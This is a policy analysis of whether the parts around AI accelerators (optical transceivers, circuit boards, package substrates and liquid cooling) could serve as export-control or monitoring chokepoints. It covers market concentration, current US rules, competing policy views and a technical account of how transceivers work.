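# Cooling, Optics, Circuit Boards and Substrates as Chokepoints for AI Compute

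## What makes a part a chokepoint, and what surrounds an AI chip

Compute governance is the attempt to influence AI development through the computing hardware it needs. It has mostly meant export controls on accelerators, the chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs. But an accelerator needs other parts to work. It sits on a small, dense board called a package substrate, which sits on a larger circuit board. Optical modules link it to thousands of other accelerators, and in the newest machines circulating liquid cools it. Different firms in different countries make each of these parts. Could a government use them, as well as or instead of the chip, to limit or monitor the building of AI computing power?

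The question arises partly because companies have found ways around chip controls. The Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia and AMD designed accelerators for China that fell just below the US thresholds, and how Chinese firms restructured to escape blacklisting. China also has its own accelerators. Huawei developed its Ascend chips despite the controls and, in the US government's assessment, in violation of them. Ascend chips need substrates, boards, optical links and cooling just as Nvidia chips do, so control over the supply of any of those parts would also affect Chinese-designed computers.

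### Why governments started with the chip

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why hardware is a good place to govern AI. It compares computing power with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things an AI developer needs, and finds that computing power scores highest on four properties.

Detectability means that outsiders can notice large-scale AI computing. The biggest AI computers contain tens of thousands of chips and occupy buildings as large as several football fields. An eight-chip system of Nvidia's H100 generation draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 such chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding storage, networking and cooling. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does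 not reveal which models run in it. Training spread over many smaller sites would be even harder to detect.

Excludability means that whoever holds the hardware can keep others from using it. A developer must own chips or rent time on someone else's, and the owner can cut a tenant off. Data and algorithms are less excludable because anyone can copy them almost for free once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

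Quantifiability means that regulators can measure computing power. They can count chips, and each chip has a measurable speed, memory capacity and rate of communication with its neighbours. Sastry and colleagues note that large installations also need high-speed networking, cooling and energy equipment, and that an observer can use this equipment to estimate how much computing power an operator has.

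A supply chain is concentrated when a few firms dominate key steps and newcomers cannot add capacity quickly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of advanced AI chips. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

The surrounding parts share these properties unevenly. Pumps are as excludable as chips, because the holder of either can refuse to hand it over. But a pump's contribution to computing is harder to measure. A chip is rated in operations per second, while a pump has a flow rate, which limits how much heat it can help remove and therefore how much power the chips can draw. The number of calculations chips perform per watt changes with every generation. Concentration in the chip industry also doesn't guarantee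 concentration in the industries that make the surrounding parts.

### The path of a signal and of a watt

An accelerator package usually holds one or more processing chips, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them that supply data. Advanced packaging joins the chips and memory into one working unit, and TSMC's CoWoS is the best-known version. A signal traveling from this unit to another accelerator passes through the other parts in turn.

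The silicon in an AI chip is first mounted on a package substrate, whose fine wiring layers fan out from contacts a fraction of a millimetre apart on the silicon side to contacts roughly a millimetre apart on the circuit board side. AI accelerators have grown much larger than ordinary processors, so their substrates need more area and more layers. A larger substrate warps more readily when heated, and a single flaw in it can ruin a package full of expensive silicon.

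The circuit board underneath carries signals between accelerators, processors, switches and connectors, and distributes power to them. AI servers and switches use high-layer boards, which have many wiring layers pressed into one panel. Ordinary board material absorbs too much of the signal at the signalling speeds of current accelerators, so makers must use low-loss laminates and glass cloth, and must drill and align every layer precisely.

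At these speeds, copper cable can carry the signal a few metres at most, which is often enough inside one rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. For longer distances, an optical transceiver turns the electrical signal into light, and a matching module at the far end of the fibre turns it back. Training a large model divides one calculation among thousands of accelerators that must continually exchange results, so an AI cluster needs a great many transceivers. Each new generation of transceivers needs faster lasers and electronics. Some manufacturers now put the optical parts beside the switch chip, an arrangement known as co-packaged optics.

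Power enters through the board, where converters step the voltage down to about a volt. A very large current then flows up through the substrate into the silicon, where nearly all the power becomes heat. In a liquid-cooled rack, metal cold plates with fine internal channels press against the chips and pass that heat to a coolant. Hoses and manifolds carry the coolant to a coolant distribution unit, which pumps the coolant and transfers its heat through a heat exchanger to the building's water loop. AI racks are harder to cool because they are so dense. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators and draws about 120 kilowatts, which produces far more heat than fans can comfortably remove. A leak or blocked channel can disable very expensive equipment.

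### Four tests, and two uses

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control, that buyers cannot quickly replace, and that some government has jurisdiction over. The later sections apply these three tests (concentration of supply, difficulty of substitution, and jurisdiction) to each part, along with a fourth, traceability, which is how well an outsider can follow a part from its maker to its final user.

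A buyer can substitute for a scarce part by turning to another supplier, designing the part out, using fewer of them, or waiting for someone to build a new factory. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, finds that users of scarce minerals mostly economise and seldom switch. The amount of rare earths used per unit has fallen nearly 30 per cent since 2010. Copper has cost more than three and a half times as much as aluminium for most of the past five years, yet the wholesale switch to aluminium that analysts expected at a ratio of three has not happened. Minerals are only an analogy for manufactured parts, but the finding suggests asking how much of a part a buyer can do without, as well as whether a replacement exists. The answer also depends on time. Where firms built a concentrated industry, other firms can build a rival one, so a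 government that controls the first gains only the delay until they do.

Jurisdiction depends on where suppliers are, which firm-level market shares can conceal. For the organisations that develop frontier AI models, Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of about 490 when each organisation counts separately and more than 5,500 when they are grouped by country. One government may therefore have authority over an industry full of competing firms. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. An American policymaker cannot use a near-monopoly like this as a chokepoint, because that requires a government with authority over the suppliers that is willing to act for the same purpose.

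A government can use its control over a part for denial (stopping or slowing someone's building of AI computing power) or for monitoring (learning who is building what from sales, shipments or visible features). The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman made a similar distinction in 2019. As Akimitsu summarises their work, a state with jurisdiction over the central nodes of an economic network can cut adversaries off or gather information from what passes through them. Farrell and Newman call these the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect.

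Denial requires that substitutes be scarce and that nearly every capable supplier comply. One uncontrolled factory with spare capacity can undo it. Monitoring tolerates gaps better. If a supplier with a tenth of the market reports nothing, an estimate of total construction may be off by about a tenth, provided that the builders with something to hide do not all buy from that supplier. But monitoring requires that parts be traceable and that the number of parts have a steady relation to the amount of computing. Inspectors learn little about AI from a part that ordinary data centres buy in bulk, even if they can follow every unit.

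The two uses also interfere with each other. A buyer who expects to lose access has good reason to find suppliers the government cannot monitor, so trying to deny access may deprive the government of useful information.

### Measuring concentration

The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use when they review mergers. If supplier *i* has a share *s*ᵢ of the market, written as a fraction, then

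HHI = 10,000 × Σ *s*ᵢ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is calculated by squaring each supplier's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so ten equal firms score only 1,000. The score is often easiest to read as an equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is 10,000 divided by the index. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

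Akimitsu applies the index to successive steps in making AI. The figures below, as of July 2026, are benchmarks for the parts around the chip.

| Step | Leading suppliers' share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
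| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

The memory score is consistent with three firms holding 57, 22 and 21 per cent of sales. The packaging score of 8,100 is the square of one firm's 90 per cent share. Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small suppliers that the data do not list separately, so such scores are lower bounds. The error is slight, because a single rival with the remaining tenth of packaging would raise the index only to 8,200. The shares come from market trackers and shift from quarter to quarter, so a difference of a few hundred points between two parts means little.

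A high index shows leverage only if the analyst has drawn the market's boundary where substitution becomes hard. Akimitsu argues that the steps in the table meet this condition because a user cannot get round any of them. That is reasonable for most of them, but even ASML's monopoly is less absolute than a score of 10,000 suggests. Sastry and colleagues note an argument that chipmakers could print advanced chips with other machines, though much less efficiently. The right boundary is not obvious for the parts around the chip. Many firms make pumps, but far fewer make coolant distribution units that a server manufacturer has approved for a particular rack. The index would therefore be low for pumps but high for approved units, and choosing between these markets requires knowing how long it takes to approve another supplier.

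Akimitsu also cautions about cheap inputs. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ per cent. Doubling the price of a part that makes up 1 per cent of a server's cost would therefore add about 1 per cent to that cost, too little for any AI developer to notice. But without the part there may be no working server at any price, so the threat is losing the supply.

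Denying a buyer a cheap part is attractive because lacking it can halt an expensive machine. But the buyer of an expensive machine can also afford to pay ten times the normal price for a smuggled part or a clumsy domestic copy. A control therefore has to keep the parts from arriving, since raising their price achieves almost nothing. Low prices can also explain how an industry became concentrated. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared.

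### What American export law covers now

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which can require a licence because of what an item is, who will receive it, or what the recipient will do with it.

Export controls on items focus on the chip and closely related products. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists supercomputers, advanced chips and anything containing them, certain high-bandwidth memory and certain servers. Controls on equipment for advanced packaging have also applied to all of China since 2024. But in September 2025, the Congressional Research Service still described materials and intermediate goods as among the parts of the supply chain open to China.

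The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also controls advanced chips. In force since 19 November, it requires a licence to send them to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government never enforced.

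According to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the data-centre provision covers advanced chips, computers containing them and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory as a separate item. It applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. About 760 H100s would reach that level.

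Controls on recipients work through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American officials consider a threat to national security or foreign policy. A listing can cover goods that no item control describes, so it can block shipments of pumps and circuit boards as well as chips. The list is weak because it applies only to named organisations. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Honor, which escaped the restrictions on Huawei after Huawei sold it in 2020. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) extended the list's restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended that rule weeks later. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027.

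Controls on use are the most likely source of existing authority over ordinary parts, because one of them covers supercomputers in China. *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) requires a licence for goods that the exporter knows will help to build, install, run or repair a supercomputer in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or will go into components for such a machine. The regulations define a supercomputer by its speed and the space it fills, and a large AI cluster easily meets that definition.

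However, the rule's list of goods is narrow, so it does not automatically cover everything that goes into a supercomputer. The list consists of integrated circuits in six numbered control categories, and computers, electronic assemblies and components in six categories, several of which are also in the first group. General-purpose pumps, fibre and glass cloth are in none of these categories. A finished circuit board or a high-speed link might be, depending on how the exporter must classify that product.

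By contrast, the neighbouring provision on chip factories covers any item under US jurisdiction if the exporter knows that it will be used to develop or make chips at a Chinese plant that produces advanced ones. An American pump therefore needs a licence if it is going to such a plant, but generally not if it is going to an AI data centre. Package substrates fall between the two provisions, because the factory provision excludes assembly, testing and packaging steps that don't change the chip's technology level.

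The Bureau could close much of this gap without writing a new rule. The same section allows it to notify a company that a particular shipment of any item under US jurisdiction needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a Chinese supercomputer. One letter could therefore bring an American maker of cooling equipment under control. But this power covers only items under US jurisdiction. As Morgan Lewis explains, Washington asserts authority over some goods made entirely abroad with American technology, but each such claim applies to specified items, countries or companies. A Japanese film or a Chinese transceiver is not covered merely because someone installs it next to an American chip. The regulation also provides that where a foreign product outside US control does the same job, officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal.

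American policy already makes limited use of cooling as a source of information. In guidance of May 2025, which Morgan Lewis reproduces in part, the Bureau told chip exporters to treat it as a warning sign if a data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling capacity and floor space to run what it has ordered, since the chips may be going somewhere else. It also said that sites able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips merit extra scrutiny. Ten megawatts would power about 7,800 H100s, ten times as many as the November 2026 rule allows without a licence, so a site could exceed the rule's computing limit while staying far below the 10-megawatt threshold.

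## Four views on reaching beyond the chip

American export law does not restrict most of the parts around the chip, and people who work on AI hardware disagree about whether it should. Some would deny China every important input that it cannot yet make. Others would focus on the chip, because they expect wider controls to hurt the United States and its allies more than China. Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements are mainly interested in what can be learned from purchases of these parts. Some analysts think that China has the leverage, and that the urgent task is therefore to make American data centres less dependent on Chinese parts and materials. Few of these people have written about cooling, boards, substrates and optics as a group, so each position rests partly on arguments about related goods.

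### Widening denial

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued forcefully for broader controls in April 2026. Its main example is chipmaking equipment. In 2019 the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines out of China, and the committee says this is why China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. Controls on the older deep ultraviolet machines came later and covered only some Chinese factories. China's share of ASML's sales of these older machines rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024, and Chinese spending on foreign chipmaking equipment reached $38 billion in 2024. The committee concludes that controls work when governments apply them "early and broadly", before buyers can stock up, and to a whole country rather than to named firms.

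The preference for countrywide controls arises because factories inside China are hard to monitor. American officials need Chinese permission to check where a machine has gone. Arranging a visit can take weeks or months, and Chinese security personnel escort the visitors. A new factory may also buy all its tools before governments agree that it is advanced enough to restrict. The committee thinks this could happen at Huali Microelectronics, which is reportedly preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai. Under a countrywide ban, officials would only have to stop the machine at the border.

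The committee wants countrywide controls on "chokepoint tools and components", but its recommendations concern chipmaking tools, chips, cloud access and AI models. Nobody appears to have published a full case for denying China the optics, boards, substrates or cooling equipment that go into an AI data centre. The market-research firm TrendForce says in a report sold through GII Research that optical interconnects face no embargo of their own, only "collateral controls", the side effects of restrictions on advanced computing.

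High-bandwidth memory, however, offers a precedent for restricting parts other than the processor, because the United States already restricts its sale to China as a separate part. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimate that Chinese factories could make enough processor silicon for roughly 1.2 million Huawei Ascend chips in 2027 even with very poor yields, and for more than 6 million under favourable assumptions. They expect a memory shortage to keep the number of finished accelerators lower, since the Chinese memory maker CXMT has yet to prove that it can produce high-bandwidth memory in volume. If a memory shortage can hold back a processor that China is able to make, a shortage of substrate film or lasers might do the same.

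Allied firms make some of the relevant inputs. According to Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, Chinese transceiver makers rely on signal processors from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, and on lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric. Chinese-designed computers may also need more of the surrounding equipment. Goujon and colleagues report that Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 for the same computing power. It therefore needs about 2.5 times as much cooling.

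Another argument for denial holds even if China finds a substitute. The committee objects to sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China partly because each one uses packaging capacity and memory that American data centres could have had. Similarly, withholding any part in short supply from Chinese buyers would leave more for everyone else, at least until new factories opened.

But chipmaking tools are an unusually favourable example. A country that cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines loses the best way of making a whole generation of chips. Server parts are smaller and cheaper, and every new data centre needs more of them, so officials would have to stop shipment after shipment for as long as the policy lasted. Stockpiles are less of a problem with parts, because stored lasers run out as construction continues, while the lithography machines that Chinese firms bought before the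 controls tightened can run for years. Advocates of wider denial must therefore assume that China depends on a few parts which it can't soon make or smuggle in quantity, and that the governments with jurisdiction over the makers, often Japan's or Taiwan's, will cooperate. The MATCH Act, a bill that the committee supports, would have Washington seek their agreement first and then use its own rules on foreign-made goods to close any remaining gaps.

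### Staying with the chip

People who would limit controls to the chip can point out that many of the other parts already come from China. Transceivers are the clearest example. Cignal AI (2026), a research firm that covers the optical industry, acknowledges that most high-end lasers come from outside China but finds that the capacity to assemble and test finished modules is harder to expand. Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer outside China, would need years to replace the Chinese suppliers Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine.

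If Washington stopped sales of lasers to those Chinese firms, most of the modules they could no longer make would have gone to American data centres. Counterpoint Research reports that overseas buyers, primarily large American cloud companies, account for more than 90 per cent of the leading Chinese makers' revenue from the fastest modules, which carry 800 gigabits a second or more. The Chinese makers could also save whatever lasers they had for customers at home. American companies have objected to much milder measures. The Global Times' *What Washington risks by tightening tech curbs on China?* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, cites a Reuters report that Microsoft and several trade groups lobbied against a bar on importing new Chinese models.

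Another reason to focus on chips is that tracking them might be enough. A regulator who knew the location of every accelerator would gain little from also tracking the equipment around it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI. The supply restrictions they identify cover chipmaking equipment, chips and remote access to computing, with no category for optics, boards, substrates or cooling equipment. They judge that governments could keep new AI chips inside monitored data centres by following each one from the factory to its installation. The chip industry is so concentrated that in the worst case governments could halt production.

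That reasoning works best for chips from TSMC. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and no foreign regulator can track chips leaving an SMIC factory without Beijing's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, but that requires an agreement that China has joined or that others can enforce against it. Without one, chip tracking leaves out Chinese-designed accelerators, for which control over other parts might be most useful.

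Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London policy institute, also questions whether chips will remain a chokepoint. Growing demand for AI gives smugglers strong incentives to evade controls. Developers can get better results from the same hardware with more efficient algorithms and model designs, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done. A country without the most powerful models can still benefit by quickly spreading adequate AI through its economy. The comment concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and recommends several layers of governance: thresholds on computing power, limits on queries to models, and identity checks on users of frontier systems in the cloud.

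Chatham House thinks that progress in AI depends less and less on hardware, which weakens the case for controlling more of it, such as pumps and transceivers. But Chinese developers give reason to doubt that hardware is becoming less important. According to Goujon and colleagues, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that computing resources were the main cause of China's gap with the United States. He said that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions. Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023. Efficiency has kept Chinese companies close to the frontier, but they still want more hardware than they can get.

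The case for restricting only the chip also assumes that China could replace all the surrounding parts with similar ease. If China can make its own pumps, transceivers and circuit boards, a single imported glass cloth or insulating film could still be hard to replace, so some parts might be good targets even if most are not.

### Monitoring without denial

Equipment purchases can reveal what a buyer is building even when nobody could stop the construction. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) suggested that inspectors could look for undeclared data centres by monitoring purchases of the equipment used to build and operate them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take up the idea in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. They argue that because AI data centres contain many specialised components besides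 chips, statements and documents from suppliers could expose a hidden data centre.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), would use sales records in a similar way, though mainly those for chips. Governments would have to declare their computing hardware, and inspectors would compare the declarations with sellers' records. They could check limited samples instead of reading every company's books. Scher and colleagues reason that even a classified government programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Inspectors who got inside a suspicious building would immediately be able to tell what it was from the server racks and cooling equipment.

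Records of other parts could be useful because information about chips is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after more investigation. Finding the chips is harder than finding their owners. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold 15 per cent of the chips, though its survey looked only for large sites. An owner can keep chips in a warehouse or move them between countries, but someone has to deliver a large cooling system to a particular site and install it there.

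*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a country could hide AI training on the seabed. It concludes that supply-chain measures and satellite imagery together would probably be powerful tools for tracking construction, when most parts are bought, but that a finished site would be much harder to detect. It also finds that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be an easier way to hide it, because the equipment could arrive in ordinary shipments and the workers' movements would not stand out.

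Researchers who favour verification disagree about how far to rely on signs of this kind. Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue in "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers", an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that detecting rogue data centres looks difficult, and they recommend tracking the chips instead. Koopmanschap and Barten find that large cooling plants make data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts recognisable from above, but that smaller sites blend in with hospitals, hotels and offices. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists as open questions what the key bottlenecks in the AI chip supply chain are, ideally those specific to AI, and how to keep them relevant.

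Monitoring also depends on someone handing over the records. If China joined a treaty, Beijing could require its companies to report their sales. Without a treaty, Washington would have to rely on allied suppliers, which Chinese builders could avoid wherever a domestic firm made the same product. For transceivers, China may already have better information than the United States. Innolight and Eoptolink sell so much to American data centres that their order books are probably a good guide to how fast those data centres are growing. American officials have no comparable view of purchases inside China.

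### Reducing dependence on China

The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a commentary from a policy organisation, argues that those sales endanger the United States. A single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators needs nearly 18,500 transceivers. Eight of the ten largest suppliers are Chinese, and two of them, Innolight and Eoptolink, together supply most of the high-speed modules in American data centres. In October 2025 Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary of war, recommended adding both to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which is often a first step towards a ban on government purchases. Energy providers and telecommunications companies also rely on transceivers, so an interruption in supply would affect them as well as AI.

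Some inputs that look like allied strengths depend on China further up the supply chain. The lasers in fast transceivers use indium phosphide, which has no ready substitute. China produces about 70 per cent of the world's indium and has been slow to approve exports of indium phosphide since it imposed controls in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *China tightens indium phosphide checks as AI demand climbs*, a news report of June 2026. Creamer Media's *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, from the same month, reports that Jim Anderson, chief executive of the American laser maker Coherent, travelled to China with a business delegation in May partly to complain about the delays. China could respond to American restrictions on laser sales by withholding the indium phosphide that American companies need to make the lasers.

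Goujon and colleagues make the broadest version of this argument. They divide the technology behind AI into eight layers and use market shares to score the United States, its partners and China from 0 to 4 on each layer. The partners are the other G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
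| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In semiconductors, the United States scores barely higher than China, and nearly all of the advantage comes from its partners. Washington therefore can't deny much in this layer unless other governments agree or it can compel their companies, whereas one government controls China's strength in raw materials.

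The scores are less informative about the parts around the chip. None of the eight layers separates out circuit boards, substrates, cooling equipment or the transceivers inside data centres. The score for cloud infrastructure reflects the capacity and spending of the companies that run data centres, regardless of who made the equipment. Averages can also hide a chokepoint, because one irreplaceable product has little effect on the score of a layer with many products.

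Refiners produce only tiny quantities of germanium, as a by-product of zinc, but makers of optical fibre need it for the core that carries the light. Goujon and colleagues put China's share of production at about 79 per cent and note that a rack of AI processors can require dozens of times as much fibre as a conventional server rack. China began restricting germanium exports in 2023 in response to American chip controls. Goujon and colleagues expect China to consider similar retaliation, perhaps with tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, if the MATCH Act passes.

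China has also tried to extend its authority to goods that other countries make. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences to trade magnets, or products containing them, if at least 0.1 per cent of the content was Chinese dysprosium or terbium. China delayed the rule by a year as part of a trade truce with the United States. Goujon and colleagues doubt that China could enforce the rule everywhere, but they think threatening chosen companies with it might be enough to influence other governments.

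Their remedy is a coalition that creates a market outside China large enough to support new suppliers. Governments could agree to buy set quantities, guarantee minimum prices and adopt common security standards that exclude Chinese equipment. But the International Energy Agency estimates that rare earth mines outside China take an average of about eight years to develop, so China would keep much of its leverage until the end of the decade even if diversification went well.

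The urgency depends on whether Beijing would cut off supplies. Innolight earned 87 per cent of its 2024 revenue abroad and Eoptolink 78 per cent, so an embargo on transceivers would badly damage two of China's most successful exporters. Germanium is a better weapon because China would lose very little income by withholding it. An analyst could reasonably worry about Chinese materials but think an embargo on finished modules unlikely.

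### Where the views part

These positions overlap more than their advocates' tone suggests. Goujon and colleagues, for example, like the committee, regard allied dominance in semiconductors as the main constraint on China's advanced chips. Most of the remaining disagreement concerns four points.

**Who controls supply.** Control can differ from one step of production to the next. A Chinese company may assemble a transceiver in Thailand using an American laser grown on a material that needs a Chinese export licence. Counterpoint Research says Innolight and Eoptolink have built large production lines in Thailand. A rule that applies to goods from China would miss that transceiver, but a rule based on the owner's nationality would cover it. Control also depends on the type of transceiver. Cignal AI finds that non-Chinese companies manufacturing outside China dominate the supply of coherent transceivers,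 which carry data over longer distances. Advocates of denial and people who fear Chinese leverage could both be right, because denial requires just one essential input that only allied firms can make, and Chinese leverage requires just one that only China can make.

**How fast buyers adapt.** Someone who expects Chinese firms to replace a Japanese film within two years, but doesn't expect American firms to replace Chinese transceivers as quickly, would need to explain the difference, as would someone who expects the opposite. The evidence from chipmaking tools is mixed. Foreign firms still hold about three-quarters of the Chinese market, but Goujon and colleagues calculate that sales by China's top five toolmakers have lately grown 36 per cent a year, while the five leading foreign firms' sales in China have fallen 3 per cent a year. A two-year delay would also matter far more to someone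 who expects decisive advances in AI within that time than to someone planning for 2035, as Goujon and colleagues do.

**The parts may be hard to track.** Even chips are hard to track. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes a smuggling case in which warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia processors with an invented brand name and declared them as "adapters". In another case, TSMC made nearly three million processor dies for the Chinese design firm Sophgo, which diverted them to Huawei. Customs officers would probably find unmarked hoses and circuit boards even harder to identify. But a company that installs and services a cooling system may know where it ended up, while a chip distributor often doesn't know where its chips went. If so, cooling equipment could be useful to monitor even if it is a poor target for denial.

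**What earlier controls achieved.** The committee's model is the ban on extreme ultraviolet machines, which has held since 2019. Chatham House points instead to Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone that appeared in 2023 despite American controls. The two examples are compatible, since China built the phone but still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. People who cite them disagree partly about the value of a partial delay. Neither example involves a cheap part with many possible makers, so the results of controls on ordinary components would be better evidence about pumps, boards and transceivers.

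## Optical transceivers and the lasers inside them

An optical transceiver is a metal module, roughly as long as a finger, that plugs into a switch or server at one end and takes a fibre at the other. Chinese companies assemble most of the transceivers in AI data centres. American and Japanese companies make most of the fast lasers inside them, many on wafers produced in China. The US and Chinese governments can therefore each interrupt production at some stage, and an interruption by either would hurt the other country.

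### From electricity to light and back

A switch chip sends data to the module along several parallel electrical lanes. An 800-gigabit module usually has eight lanes of 100 gigabits a second, and a 1.6-terabit module has eight lanes of 200. The signal weakens and blurs as it crosses the circuit board, so a digital signal processor inside the module cleans it up and restores its timing. Most fast modules use a format called PAM4, which has four levels of brightness instead of just on and off. Each pulse carries two bits, so a 100-gigabit lane needs only about 50 billion pulses a second. But four levels are harder to tell apart than two, which is one reason fast modules need so much processing.

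A laser supplies the transceiver's light. For all but the shortest links, manufacturers grow the laser in thin layers on a wafer of indium phosphide, because the semiconductors that grow well on this crystal emit infrared light at the wavelengths glass fibre carries best. Links of up to about a hundred metres can use a cheaper laser grown on gallium arsenide.

A modulator then varies the light to match the data. In an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), the laser and modulator share one indium phosphide chip. The laser shines constantly, and the modulator absorbs more or less of the light as the voltage across it changes. A silicon photonics module instead uses a simpler continuous-wave laser and a separate silicon chip. The chip splits the beam among several lanes and modulates each one, so the module needs fewer lasers. A 400-gigabit module typically contains four EMLs or two continuous-wave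 lasers, and a 1.6-terabit module contains eight EMLs or four continuous-wave lasers.

At the far end of the fibre, a photodetector turns the light into a weak electric current, an amplifier strengthens it, and another signal processor determines which of the four levels the transmitter sent. Traffic runs both ways, so every module has a transmitter and a receiver.

Module makers must align the laser, silicon and fibre very precisely. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) attributes the leading manufacturers' position to their ability to align parts to within nanometres while discarding few modules. The module must also dissipate its heat. Marvell's *The Future of Optical Technology* puts the power consumption of a 1.6-terabit module built around the company's newest signal processor at 22 watts or less.

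### Who makes the modules

Quarterly revenue from optical components for data centres more than doubled in a year, reaching $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026). Manufacturers shipped almost 20 million modules of 400 gigabits per second or faster that quarter, 145 per cent more than a year earlier. Cignal AI credits Innolight with $2.6 billion, or 34 per cent of revenue, and Eoptolink with $1.1 billion, or 14 per cent. Companies headquartered in China together took about 60 per cent of revenue.

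Innolight's lead is recent. Innolight and the American company Coherent each sold about $1.4 billion of transceivers in the whole of 2022, according to the *LightTrends Newsletter* from LightCounting, another firm that tracks the optical industry. Innolight now sells nearly twice that much in three months. LightCounting thought at the time that Cisco and Huawei might lead the industry by the end of the decade, because they had far greater resources. Market shares can evidently change within a few years, though Innolight, which gained the most, did so by building factories faster than its rivals while demand was soaring.

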